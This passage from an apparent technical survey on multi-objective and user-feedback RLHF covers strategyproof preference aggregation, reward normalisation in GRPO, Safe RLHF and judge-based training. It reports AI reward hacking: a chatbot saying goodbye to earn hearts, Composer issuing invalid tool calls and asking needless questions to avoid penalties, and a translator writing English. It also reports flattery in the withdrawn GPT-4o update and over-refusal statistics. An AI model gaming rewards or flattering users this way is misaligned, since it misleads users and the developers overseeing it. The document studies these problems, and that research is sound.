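$$\sqrt{\frac{mK\log(n/m)}{n}} \;+\; \text{average mismatch between people and their clusters}$$

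where m is the number of features, K the number of clusters and n the number of comparisons per person. With few clusters, people with different tastes have to share a reward function, which makes the second part large. Adding clusters reduces the mismatch but leaves less data for each one, so quadrupling K doubles the first part.

Park and colleagues tested both approaches on the five most active raters in a dataset of Reddit summaries, using 5,373 comparisons from each, an amount few raters provide. Personal and clustered reward models based on Llama-3-8B both predicted these raters' choices significantly better than a single model. Retraining only the last layer worked less well, so the shared features had to adapt too.

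### Raters who exaggerate

If one policy combines the groups' preferences, a rater may gain by misreporting their own. Park and colleagues give an example in which raters state how much probability each of two answers should get. One rater wants 60% for the first answer and 40% for the second, and all the others want 20% and 80%. A rule that protects the least satisfied rater takes the lowest share anyone gave each answer, here 20% and 40%, and rescales these to 33% and 67%.

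The lone rater can do better by claiming to want 87% and 13%. The lowest shares are then 20% and 13%, which rescale to 60% and 40%, the split the rater actually wanted. This works however many other raters there are. Checks on raters' reliability wouldn't catch it, because a rater can exaggerate consistently.

Park and colleagues' answer is to charge raters for the harm their reports do to others. Their rule picks the result p that minimizes the total distance d to everyone's reports, and rater i pays

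$$c_i = \sum_{j\ne i} d(P_j,\,p) \;-\; \min_{q}\sum_{j\ne i} d(P_j,\,q)$$

which is how much farther the others end up from the result because rater i took part.

For example, suppose three raters want the first answer to get 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and distance is the squared difference. The result is the average, 0.33. The first rater's distance from it is 0.071 and their charge is 0.036, for a total of 0.107. If that rater claimed to want 1.0, the result would move to 0.47 and the distance would fall to 0.018, but the charge would rise to 0.142, for a total of 0.160. The rater's total is lowest when they report honestly, whatever the others report.

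This assumes that raters trade money against influence at a known rate, and that someone can make them pay. Park and colleagues suggest that a public agency could collect a tax or AI companies could make deductions, but acknowledge that most current feedback collection has no such mechanism.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) do not use payments. They prove that raters can manipulate MaxMin-RLHF, and that a single strategic rater can ruin the policy from a related method that maximizes overall welfare. In their example, the rater pretends to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

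Preventing raters from gaining by manipulation can also reduce average utility. A classic theorem about voting implies that any method under which raters never gain by lying must, in effect, either obey one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options. In the worst case, such a method with k raters achieves only 1/k of the best possible average utility.

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that a policy can change each feature of its responses independently of the others. Their method estimates each rater's weight on every feature and takes the median. If three raters have weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 on length, the median is 0.2, and it stays there if the first rater claims 1.0. Honesty is then nearly the best strategy, and the small incentive to misreport shrinks as each rater provides more data. But a sincere strong preference has no extra effect on the median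 either. If 73% of people share the same weight, the others have no influence on it.

### Personal models and their costs

A rater whose answers shape only their own model has no reason to exaggerate. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues more broadly that personal models help people with unusual tastes without making anyone else worse off. It compares training on averaged preferences to making shoes in a single size. On LaMP, a benchmark of personalised writing and other tasks, personalised models scored 15–30% higher than models without personalisation. Users don't each need a full copy of the model, because one graphics processor can serve thousands of small add-on modules.

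The claim that nobody loses depends on predicting each person's taste correctly. In the town, a chatbot that predicts correctly 60% of the time satisfies fewer people than one that always gives short answers. Current reward models often predict poorly. In *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), two recent personalised methods picked a simulated user's preferred response in 50–59% of cases, where chance is 50%, though the underlying models were small.

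Larger reward models don't necessarily predict individual users' preferences better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested general reward models on these preferences in three subject areas. A version of InternLM2 with 7 billion parameters scored 66–75%, while one with 20 billion scored 63–67%.

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that reward models' scores for personalised responses correlated with people's ratings at only about 0.3. However, the raters agreed only moderately with each other, and they weren't the users the responses were written for.

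Knowing more about users can also make a chatbot flatter them. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 US college students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then asked five models for personal advice, with and without information about these users, and had another language model judge whether the answers were too agreeable.

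Adding a memory profile, a summary of what the chatbot had learned about the user, raised this measure by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. For Llama 4 Scout, the students' full conversations raised agreement by 25%, but artificial conversations unrelated to the user also raised it by 15%, so some of the effect may come from long conversations in general. These models personalised their answers using text in the prompt, not separate reward models, but a reward model trained on one person's approval could also learn to favour agreement if that person likes it.

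Gârbacea accepts that personalisation can trap people in their current opinions, help companies manipulate them and expose private facts. The privacy risk is hard to avoid. For example, the college-admissions chatbot would have to know or infer which students had little money in order to tell only them about the Pell Grant. But she argues that a single model for everyone also narrows the range of opinion, citing a study in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question.

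She therefore proposes personalisation within limits. Tone, length, format and technical level can follow the user's preferences. Sensitive and value-laden topics need safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what the system has inferred about them. Factual accuracy, safety and protection of others from harm should be the same for everyone, which would also give auditors a common standard to check against.

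The limits are hard to draw in cases like those Jain and colleagues studied. When someone asks whether they were wrong in a quarrel, a gentler answer may be a matter of tone, but an answer that hides their share of the blame is inaccurate. Someone also has to decide on the common rules, and people disagree about those too. Training separate reward models can't resolve that disagreement, because the rules have to be the same for everyone.

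## Trading off several objectives in one policy

Developers often know which criterion each judgement reflects, because they asked annotators separately about helpfulness and safety. Even if all annotators agree on both questions, the more helpful response may not be the safer one. A single policy for everyone then needs a rule for how much helpfulness to give up for safety, and vice versa.

### Clicks, purchases and likes

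Search and recommendation systems have to make the same kind of choice. An online shop can rank products by how often people click on them or by how often people buy them, and a video feed can rank videos by clicks or by watch time. A simple method predicts each outcome separately and adds the predictions with weights:

$$\text{score} = w_{\text{click}}\,P(\text{click}) + w_{\text{buy}}\,P(\text{purchase})$$

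Suppose 10% of people who see product A click on it and 1% buy it, while for product B the figures are 6% and 2%. If clicks and purchases are weighted equally, A ranks first, but B ranks first once a purchase counts for more than four times as much as a click.

Another method mixes the labels before training. Each comparison between two products takes its label from purchases with, say, 70% probability and otherwise from clicks. The expected loss is then the weighted sum of the two losses. In the example, 70% of the labels favour B, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives B a lead of 0.85. If the shop instead averaged the labels first and kept only the winner, B would win every comparison by 0.7 to 0.3, and the model would not learn the size of the majority, as with majority votes.

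In *The Perfect Blend*, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024) used a signal of this kind in chatbot training at Meta. People chatted with a language model and liked or disliked each response, and the researchers trained a classifier to predict these reactions. Llama 3 then wrote four responses to each of 129,692 prompts, and for each prompt the researchers paired the responses that the classifier scored highest and lowest to form a comparison.

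In one experiment, the team merged these comparisons with others about helpfulness and safety, trained a single reward model on the mixture, and used it to train a chatbot with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The classifier's average score for the chatbot rose from 0.59 to 0.81. But the same classifier had supplied the training labels, so the gain doesn't show that real users liked the chatbot more.

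Meanwhile, the share of short programming problems that the chatbot solved fell from 51% to 0.2%. It still solved 62% when the prompt included a few worked examples, so it had not lost the ability to code. Xu and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without giving people what that reward was meant to capture.

### Why equal weights don't give equal influence

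With a separate reward model for each criterion, the simplest approach is again a weighted sum. Many developers train on this sum with an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, and each response gets an advantage:

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}, \qquad R_j = \sum_i w_i\, r_{i,j}$$

Here r_{i,j} is response j's score on criterion i, and std is the standard deviation within the group. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.

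*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much each reward influences the advantage. With equal weights and uncorrelated rewards, a reward's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 1 and readability has one of 10, the total reward has a standard deviation of √101, or about 10.05. Readability's correlation with the advantage is therefore 0.995 and accuracy's is 0.10.

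Take a translation that is two standard deviations above average on accuracy and 0.3 below average on readability. Its total is 2 − 3 = −1 relative to the average, so training makes it less likely. Ichihara and colleagues instead normalise each reward before adding:

$$A_j = \sum_i \frac{r_{i,j} - \text{mean}(r_i)}{\text{std}(r_i)}$$

The translation now gets 2 − 0.3 = 1.7, and each reward has a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage. A developer could also multiply accuracy by 10, but the right multiplier can differ between prompts and change during training.

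The team tested this on English-to-Japanese translation, with one automatic score for accuracy and another for readability. The last column shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's translations to those of the same model before training.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Readability | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | – |
| | Add, then normalise | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
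| | Normalise, then add | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | None | 0.67 | 0.66 | – |
| | Add, then normalise | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| | Normalise, then add | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |

With ordinary GRPO, Llama avoided difficult Japanese words by not writing Japanese at all. One of its translations was a simple English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability. Normalising first prevented this. The Qwen result is harder to explain. Its two scores hardly changed, yet the judge preferred its new translations 89% of the time. The judge's preference must reflect something that neither score measures.

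The order of the two steps matters even when the rewards have the same scale. Suppose there are two yes-or-no criteria and two responses. If one response meets neither criterion and the other meets one, ordinary GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. It gives exactly the same advantages if the second response meets both. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, normalise each reward first, which gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the latter case, so meeting both criteria earns twice as much. (They then rescale the advantages across the whole batch.)

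*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that adding rewards before normalising them can also magnify noise when the rewards conflict. If one response scores (1, 0) and another scores (0, 1.01), their totals differ by only 0.01, but normalising the totals turns them into −0.71 and 0.71. If each reward is normalised separately, the two cancel out and neither response is favoured.

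*BalCapRL* (2026) proves that adding rewards before normalising them hides every difference between responses with the same total, and that normalising each reward separately generally keeps such differences. But separate normalisation doesn't always keep them. Liu and colleagues say that their method would still produce a training signal for three responses that each meet exactly one of two criteria. With equal weights, however, the two normalised rewards are exact opposites, so they add up to zero.

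In tests on competition mathematics, GDPO was up to 6.3% more accurate than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and up to 2.3% more accurate with a 4-billion-parameter one. It also kept more answers short. However, if all the responses to a prompt are almost equally safe, separate normalisation gives their tiny differences in safety as much influence as large differences in helpfulness.

Developers set the trade-off in a weighted sum, but the result can still differ from what they intended. Liu and colleagues found that if one objective is much easier than another, the model often concentrates on the easy one whatever the weights. Their remedy is to count the easy reward only once the harder one reaches a threshold t:

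$$r_{\text{easy}}' = \begin{cases} r_{\text{easy}} & \text{if } r_{\text{hard}} \ge t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For example, a short answer to a mathematics problem earns credit for being short only if it is also correct.

### Compromises that no weighting picks

Suppose a policy can give three responses. Their scores for helpfulness and safety are (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (0.4, 0.4) for C. If helpfulness has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the weighted scores are

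$$A:\; w \qquad B:\; 1-w \qquad C:\; 0.4$$

The larger of w and 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so no weighting picks C. Normalising the rewards first doesn't change this. After normalisation, with equal weights, A and B each get an advantage of 0.13 and C gets −0.26.

Yet C is a reasonable choice. It is Pareto optimal among the three because no other response is at least as good on both criteria and better on one. Tossing a coin between A and B gives an average of (0.5, 0.5), which beats C on both criteria, but each user gets either an unsafe response or an unhelpful one. The choice between C and the coin toss depends on whether the developer cares about the averages or about each response.

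If C scored (0.6, 0.6), any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would pick it. A weighted sum can therefore choose a compromise, but only if no random mixture of the extremes is at least as good on both criteria.

### Limiting the average harm

Developers can maximise one reward while keeping another within a limit, instead of choosing weights. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this to helpfulness and harm. Its annotators compared responses separately on each criterion, and also labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Annotators agreed with each other more often when they judged the two criteria separately (69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety) than when they gave one overall preference (62%).

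The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model R. The harm data trains a cost model C, where a higher score means more harm. A limit on C needs a fixed zero, which Bradley–Terry scores don't have. The safety labels supply one through two extra terms in the loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_h)-C(y_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_h\,C(y_h)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(y_l)\big)$$

In each pair, y_h is the more harmful response and y_l is the less harmful one. The label s is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The extra terms push the scores of harmful responses above zero and the scores of safe responses below zero.

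The policy then has to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

where d sets how far below zero the average cost must be. To solve it, the method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and adjusts the multiplier λ during training:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,\big(\mathbb{E}[C] + d\big)$$

Suppose λ is 1 and the step size α is 0.04. If the average cost is 2 above the limit, λ rises to 1.08, and the next update puts slightly more weight on safety. If the cost is 2 below the limit, λ falls to 0.92. The developer chooses the limit, and training adjusts λ to meet it.

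Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, in three rounds. Before the second and third rounds, they searched for new prompts that provoked harmful answers. Harmful responses on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human raters also found the final model more helpful. The new prompts probably contributed to the drop in harmful responses, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of the multiplier alone.

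A comparison with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 is better evidence for the multiplier. Very high or low weights improved one criterion at the expense of the other, and even the middle weights, 1 and 2, improved the model less than Safe RLHF did, according to GPT-4. The method still needed some tuning. The researchers lowered the limit on the average cost from 0 to −3 after the first round and quadrupled the step size.

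An average limit also allows some harmful responses. If 90% of responses have a cost of −4 and 10% have a cost of +6, the average is −3 and the policy meets the limit. Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint to cover every response but switched to the average because the stricter version is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning.

Suppose the average safety score in the three-response example must be at least 0.4. The most helpful policy then never gives the compromise C. It gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, for an average of (0.6, 0.4).

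Later work has extended the method. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same multiplier update to models that also process images, and *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) studies how to combine advantages under constraints in GRPO. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off during generation. It also describes other variants that replace the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee or a condition on the whole distribution of costs.

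### Rejecting responses that fail a test

Xu and colleagues apply their limits to each response. They test it with several "judges", which can be simple programs or language models, and give it no reward if it fails any of them:

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases}\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\bar y)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ passes every judge}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here ȳ is a reference response to the same prompt. A response that scores 1 higher than ȳ gets 0.73 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Comparing responses with ȳ also puts rewards for different prompts on the same scale from 0 to 1. The method has no multiplier to adjust.

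In the three-response example, a judge that rejects any response with a safety score below 0.3 eliminates A. C is then the most helpful response left, so the policy gives C, the compromise that no weighted sum or limit on an average score would pick.

The method, called Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), also sorts prompts into tasks. Each task has its own reward model and its own set of judges, which Xu and colleagues call a mixture of judges. They argue that a fixed weighting of 90% helpfulness and 10% harmlessness may suit ordinary questions but can lead to risky answers to dangerous questions. CGPO uses a safety reward for prompts with harmful intent and a helpfulness reward for general chat, where judges check for unnecessary refusals and factual errors. For mathematics and code, programs check the answers.

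The team trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three versions of the method. The first uses an ordinary policy gradient, the second fine-tunes the model on its best passing response, and the third applies DPO to pairs of passing and failing responses. The chat column shows how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those of a version of GPT-4.

| Training | Chat | Coding | Safety violations | Harmless requests refused |
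|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.3% | 51% | 3% | 16% |
| PPO with one reward model | 24.8% | 0.2% | 3% | 12% |
| Judges, policy gradient | 25.9% | 63% | 5% | 4% |
| Judges, best response | 43.2% | 57% | 2% | 12% |
| Judges, DPO | 18.1% | 51% | 1% | 24% |

The judges prevented the collapse in coding. Without them, the policy-gradient version's scores on the same kind of coding problem also fell sharply after about 180 of 600 training steps.

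Safety and helpfulness still conflicted. The version with the fewest safety violations refused 24% of harmless requests, while the one that refused only 4% had more violations than the starting model. All three versions used the same prompts, reward models and judges. The developers had chosen the tests, but the balance between violations and needless refusals depended on the training algorithm, and choosing an algorithm isn't a choice about values.

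### Adjusting updates when objectives pull apart

Gradient methods keep the developer's weights on the objectives but change how training uses them. The gradient of a loss is the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises the loss fastest, so training moves the parameters the opposite way. With two objectives, a step that lowers their weighted loss may raise the loss on one of them.

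Suppose a model has two parameters, the gradients of its helpfulness and safety losses are g₁ = (4, 1) and g₂ = (−1, 1), and each loss has weight 0.5. The weighted gradient is g₀ = (1.5, 1). A small step against g₀ lowers each loss in proportion to the dot product of that loss's gradient with g₀. These products are 7 for helpfulness and −0.5 for safety, so the step raises the safety loss.

Conflict-averse gradient descent, a method from 2021, looks near g₀ for the direction that most helps whichever objective improves least. It uses

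$$G = g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{G_p}{\|G_p\|}, \qquad G_p=\sum_i p_i g_i$$

where c limits the size of the correction. The weights p_i add up to 1 and minimise

$$G_p\cdot g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\|G_p\|$$

With c = 0.4, the whole correction in the example goes to safety (p₁ = 0, p₂ = 1), and the new direction is about (0.99, 1.51). The dot products are 5.5 and 0.5, so both losses fall, although helpfulness improves more slowly than before.

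Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, combined this with DPO, using a separate loss for each objective and no reward model. They found that the correction could favour the objective the user cares less about, so they cap each p_i at the user's weight w_i. If the user's weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the correction's are 0.3 and 0.7, the cap changes the correction's weights to 0.3 and 0.2. The formula then rescales the correction to its full length, so the second objective still gets 40% of it, twice the user's weight. The cap has no effect when the correction goes entirely to one objective, as in the earlier example.

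Chen and colleagues prove that their method converges to a point where no small change lowers every loss at once. The ordinary weighted loss also has a gradient of zero at such a point, so the method converges to the same kind of compromise as weighted DPO. Its advantage must come from which of these points it reaches, or from how far it gets before training stops.

The researchers tested their method on 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries, with people's judgements of quality as one objective and brevity as the other. In 60% of the pairs, people judged the longer summary better. The researchers tried five weightings of the objectives and measured how strongly the trained model favoured the winning summary on each criterion. Their method gave better trade-offs between quality and brevity than weighted DPO and another recent method. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, it was the only method that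 also improved brevity in Llama 3.1 8B.

These scores come from the probabilities the model assigns to existing summaries, not from summaries it wrote. When the criteria conflict on a pair, the two scores always add up to 1, so any gain on one is a loss on the other. Only the other pairs can raise the sum. In a second test, judge models scored new summaries for quality and faithfulness to the original post, and Chen and colleagues' method again gave better combinations of the two.

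Results on helpfulness and harmlessness were more mixed. GPT-5.1, instructed to put harmlessness first, preferred the method's answers to a competitor's 79% of the time in one setting but only 43% in another. The method did worse in some settings where the user put most of the weight on harmlessness, because it gave up some harmlessness for a larger gain in helpfulness.

### Putting the weights in the prompt

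The methods described so far fix the trade-off during training, so a developer who wants several trade-offs has to train several policies. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, train a single policy that takes the weights as part of the prompt. A user might write "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" before a question. The training prompts contain many weightings, and the reward is the sum of the objectives weighted as the prompt specifies.

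The results depend on which weightings it trains on. With mostly balanced weights, the policy learned a good range of trade-offs between harmlessness and helpfulness, but hardly any range between humour and helpfulness. For the latter pair, extreme weights worked better. Lee and colleagues therefore let a second algorithm, the adversary, choose the weights that the policy currently handles worst:

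$$\max_\theta\ \min_{\alpha}\ \mathbb{E}_{w\sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[\,w\cdot J(\theta,w)\,\big]$$

Here θ is the policy's parameters, and J is the list of its average rewards on each objective when the prompt contains weights w. Dir(α) is a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random weights that add up to 1. With two objectives, the first gets an average weight of α₁/(α₁ + α₂). Large values of α keep the weights close to their average, while values below 1 make weights near 0 or 1 more likely.

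Each round has three steps:

1. Draw weights from the current distribution, and score the policy's responses to prompts that contain them.
2. Change α so that weights with low scores become more common.
3. Draw new weights and train the policy on them.

Step 2 multiplies each α_i by exp(−ηg_i), where η is a step size and g_i estimates how much the policy's average score would rise if α_i increased. Suppose α starts at (1, 1), η is 0.1, and the estimates are 2 and −1. The new values are about 0.82 and 1.11, and the second objective's average weight rises from 50% to 57%.

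Lee and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B this way and tested it with eleven weightings of harmlessness and helpfulness. Training took 8.95 hours on one GPU, compared with 102 hours for eleven separate policies and 18.5 hours or more for methods that merge or adapt fewer models. The single policy matched or beat the separate ones in the range and quality of its trade-offs. It also stayed ahead when reward models not used in training scored the same responses.

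One test prompt asked which animals a person could hunt for fun. The policy listed deer, ducks and other game when all the weight was on helpfulness, and refused to answer when all the weight was on harmlessness. With equal weights, it gave a similar list but advised the user to check local laws and get a licence. A weighted sum can find this compromise because a short warning makes the answer safer and only slightly less helpful. The policy would still never learn a compromise like C, because its reward is a weighted sum for every w.

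The percentages can also mislead users. The adversary compares responses mostly by rank, so that no reward dominates because of its scale, but the policy trains on the raw weighted rewards. If harmlessness scores vary much more than helpfulness scores, a request for 50% of each will mostly favour harmlessness.

Letting users set the trade-off suits a choice between humour and detail. But Lee and colleagues illustrate their prompt format with a question about how to make a bomb, and the person asking could request 0% harmlessness. To prevent a harmful answer, the developer would have to limit the weights that users can choose, or reject unsafe responses whatever the weights.

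## Training language models on the behaviour of their users

Chatbot companies, like search companies, can train their models on what users do. Signals such as adding a heart, copying a paragraph, complaining or leaving come from the people the chatbot serves rather than from annotators following a company's guidelines. But most answers get no visible reaction, and people react for many reasons besides the quality of the answer.

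### Love reactions at Meta

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a response to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the chatbot to get more of them.

They chose this signal partly because it predicted whether new users would come back. A first-day share of Love reactions 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. These correlations don't show that better answers caused either the Love reactions or the return visits, since people who enjoy chatting may do more of both.

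The team collected a million responses, 10% of them with a Love reaction, and trained a reward model to predict the chance that a response gets one. These labels are yes-or-no judgements of single responses from different conversations, not comparisons. To test whether such labels are good enough, the team took Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and kept one response from each pair at random. Accuracy fell by only about 3%. However, annotators had labelled each of those responses by comparing it with another answer to the same prompt, while a Love reaction may also depend on the user's mood or the stage of the conversation.

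The reward model predicted live behaviour well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between the reward model's average score for each version's responses to 10,000 fixed prompts and the change in Love reactions when real users tried that version. Meta had not trained any of these versions directly for Love reactions, so none had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

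The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with a variant of the mixture of judges, using separate prompts for helpfulness, safety and Love. All three versions used weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and only the weight on Love varied. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on Love | Love reactions per million messages | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Responses containing "bye" |
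|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 1,100 (+9.7%) | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 (+28%) | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Both increases in Love reactions were statistically significant, although the 95% interval for the smaller one runs from below 1% to nearly 19%. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero. If the larger drop, 0.25, were the same on every prompt, annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time.

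The rise in "bye" is an example of reward hacking. Users tend to add a heart when a pleasant conversation ends, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The reward model therefore gave farewells high scores, and training made the chatbot say goodbye more often. In one conversation, the version with the highest Love weight answered each of several gibberish messages with a goodbye. Both versions trained on Love also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

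Other changes were closer to what the researchers wanted. The chatbot became more cheerful, and Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. But the reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalized justified refusals because users rarely give them Love reactions. Filtering such cases out of the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward.

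Han and colleagues suggest, but did not test, counting the Love reward only when a response also scores well on helpfulness. This would still allow a goodbye when the user is leaving. GDPO uses a similar rule, counting an easy reward only once a harder one reaches a threshold.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added to its existing rewards one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

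OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Adding a new reward can weaken existing ones even if their weights stay the same. For example, if a developer weights helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 and then adds user ratings at 0.3, helpfulness falls from 70% of the total weight to 54%.

OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the problem. This explanation is tentative because the update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI reports no experiment that removed only the thumbs ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

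OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem, and none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. But A/B tests rely partly on thumbs ratings, and the model had been trained to get high ratings, so the test was not an independent check. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. OpenAI has since said that it will block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B results are good, and that it is adding tests for sycophancy.

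An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. But Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals, such as whether users come back, can be much harder to predict from individual responses. People might also keep returning to a chatbot because it flatters them.

### Retraining a coding model every five hours

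Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on what programmers do with its work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. Collect billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' sessions with the current version.
2. Turn users' responses into rewards.
3. Update the model's weights.
4. Check the new version on a set of coding tests.
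5. If it has not become significantly worse, release it to users.

Because the cycle is short, nearly all the training data comes from the model being trained. Data from an older version would make learning harder and could push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Response times also fell by 10.3%, which may explain some of the drop in dissatisfied messages. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error.

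Composer also learned two ways to avoid penalties during training. To edit a file or run a command, it has to issue a tool call in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so these calls never received a negative reward. Suppose a successful task earns 1, a failed one earns −1, and Composer has a 30% chance of success. A valid attempt then earns −0.4 on average, while an invalid call counts as 0. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

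The second problem was that Composer could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking a clarifying question instead of writing code, because part of the reward depended on its edits. Some questions are useful, but the reward did not discourage asking too many, and the share of responses with edits began to fall. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize the editing rate.

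Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users but also more likely to be caught, because people who are trying to finish their work notice when a model doesn't help. In a simulated test, the same behaviour would just earn a higher score. This safeguard depends on what users can notice, and a programmer may keep an edit for weeks before finding a bug in it. Until then, the edit counts as a success.

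### When an uncopied answer may still be good

Love reactions and surviving edits are positive signals, but their absence is ambiguous. Someone who doesn't copy an answer may dislike it, or may have learned what they needed by reading it. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) addresses this problem with a method called ImplicitRM.

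Their model of copying closely resembles the examination model for clicks. A user copies an answer if they are satisfied with it and inclined to act:

$$Y = Y^*\,T$$

Y is 1 if the user copies the answer, Y* is 1 if they are satisfied, and T is 1 if they are inclined to act. The propensity is the chance that T is 1. It may be high for a factual question, where people often paste the answer into a document, and low for casual chat.

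The method divides users' responses into four groups. Suppose the model currently estimates that a user has a 50% chance of being satisfied with an answer and a 40% chance of being inclined to act:

| Satisfied | Inclined to act | Copies the answer | Probability beforehand | Probability if not copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 20% | 0% |
| No | Yes | No | 20% | 25% |
| Yes | No | No | 30% | 37.5% |
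| No | No | No | 30% | 37.5% |

A user who copies the answer must be in the first group. If the user doesn't copy it, the last column gives the chance that they are in each of the other three groups, which is the group's probability divided by the 80% chance of no copy. There is a 37.5% chance that a user who didn't copy the answer was satisfied.

In general, if ŷ is the estimated chance of satisfaction and t̂ the estimated propensity, the chance that a user was satisfied despite not copying is

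$$w = \frac{\hat y\,(1-\hat t)}{1-\hat y\,\hat t}$$

apart from a small constant that Wang and colleagues add to the calculation. With ŷ still at 50%, w is 9% if 90% of users are inclined to act and 49% if only 5% are. Not copying is therefore strong evidence against a factual answer and almost no evidence against a reply in casual chat.

Two small neural networks estimate ŷ and t̂ from the same representation of the prompt and answer, which comes from a language model whose weights stay fixed. Each training step computes the group probabilities from the current estimates, holds them constant, and updates both networks. For the network that predicts satisfaction, the loss on one answer is

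$$-\log\hat y \;\text{ if copied}, \qquad -w\log\hat y-(1-w)\log(1-\hat y)\;\text{ if not}$$

An answer that the user did not copy therefore counts as partly a good example and partly a bad one. The other network learns the propensity in the same way, and the trained satisfaction network serves as the reward model.

Wang and colleagues prove that this loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss they would get if they knew who was satisfied. The theorem assumes that the group probabilities are correct, which requires the right values of ŷ and t̂.

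Copies alone may not reveal those values, for the same reason that clicks may not separate relevance from position. In the example, 20% of users copy the answer. For those users the satisfaction target is 1, and for the other 80% it is 0.375, so the average target is

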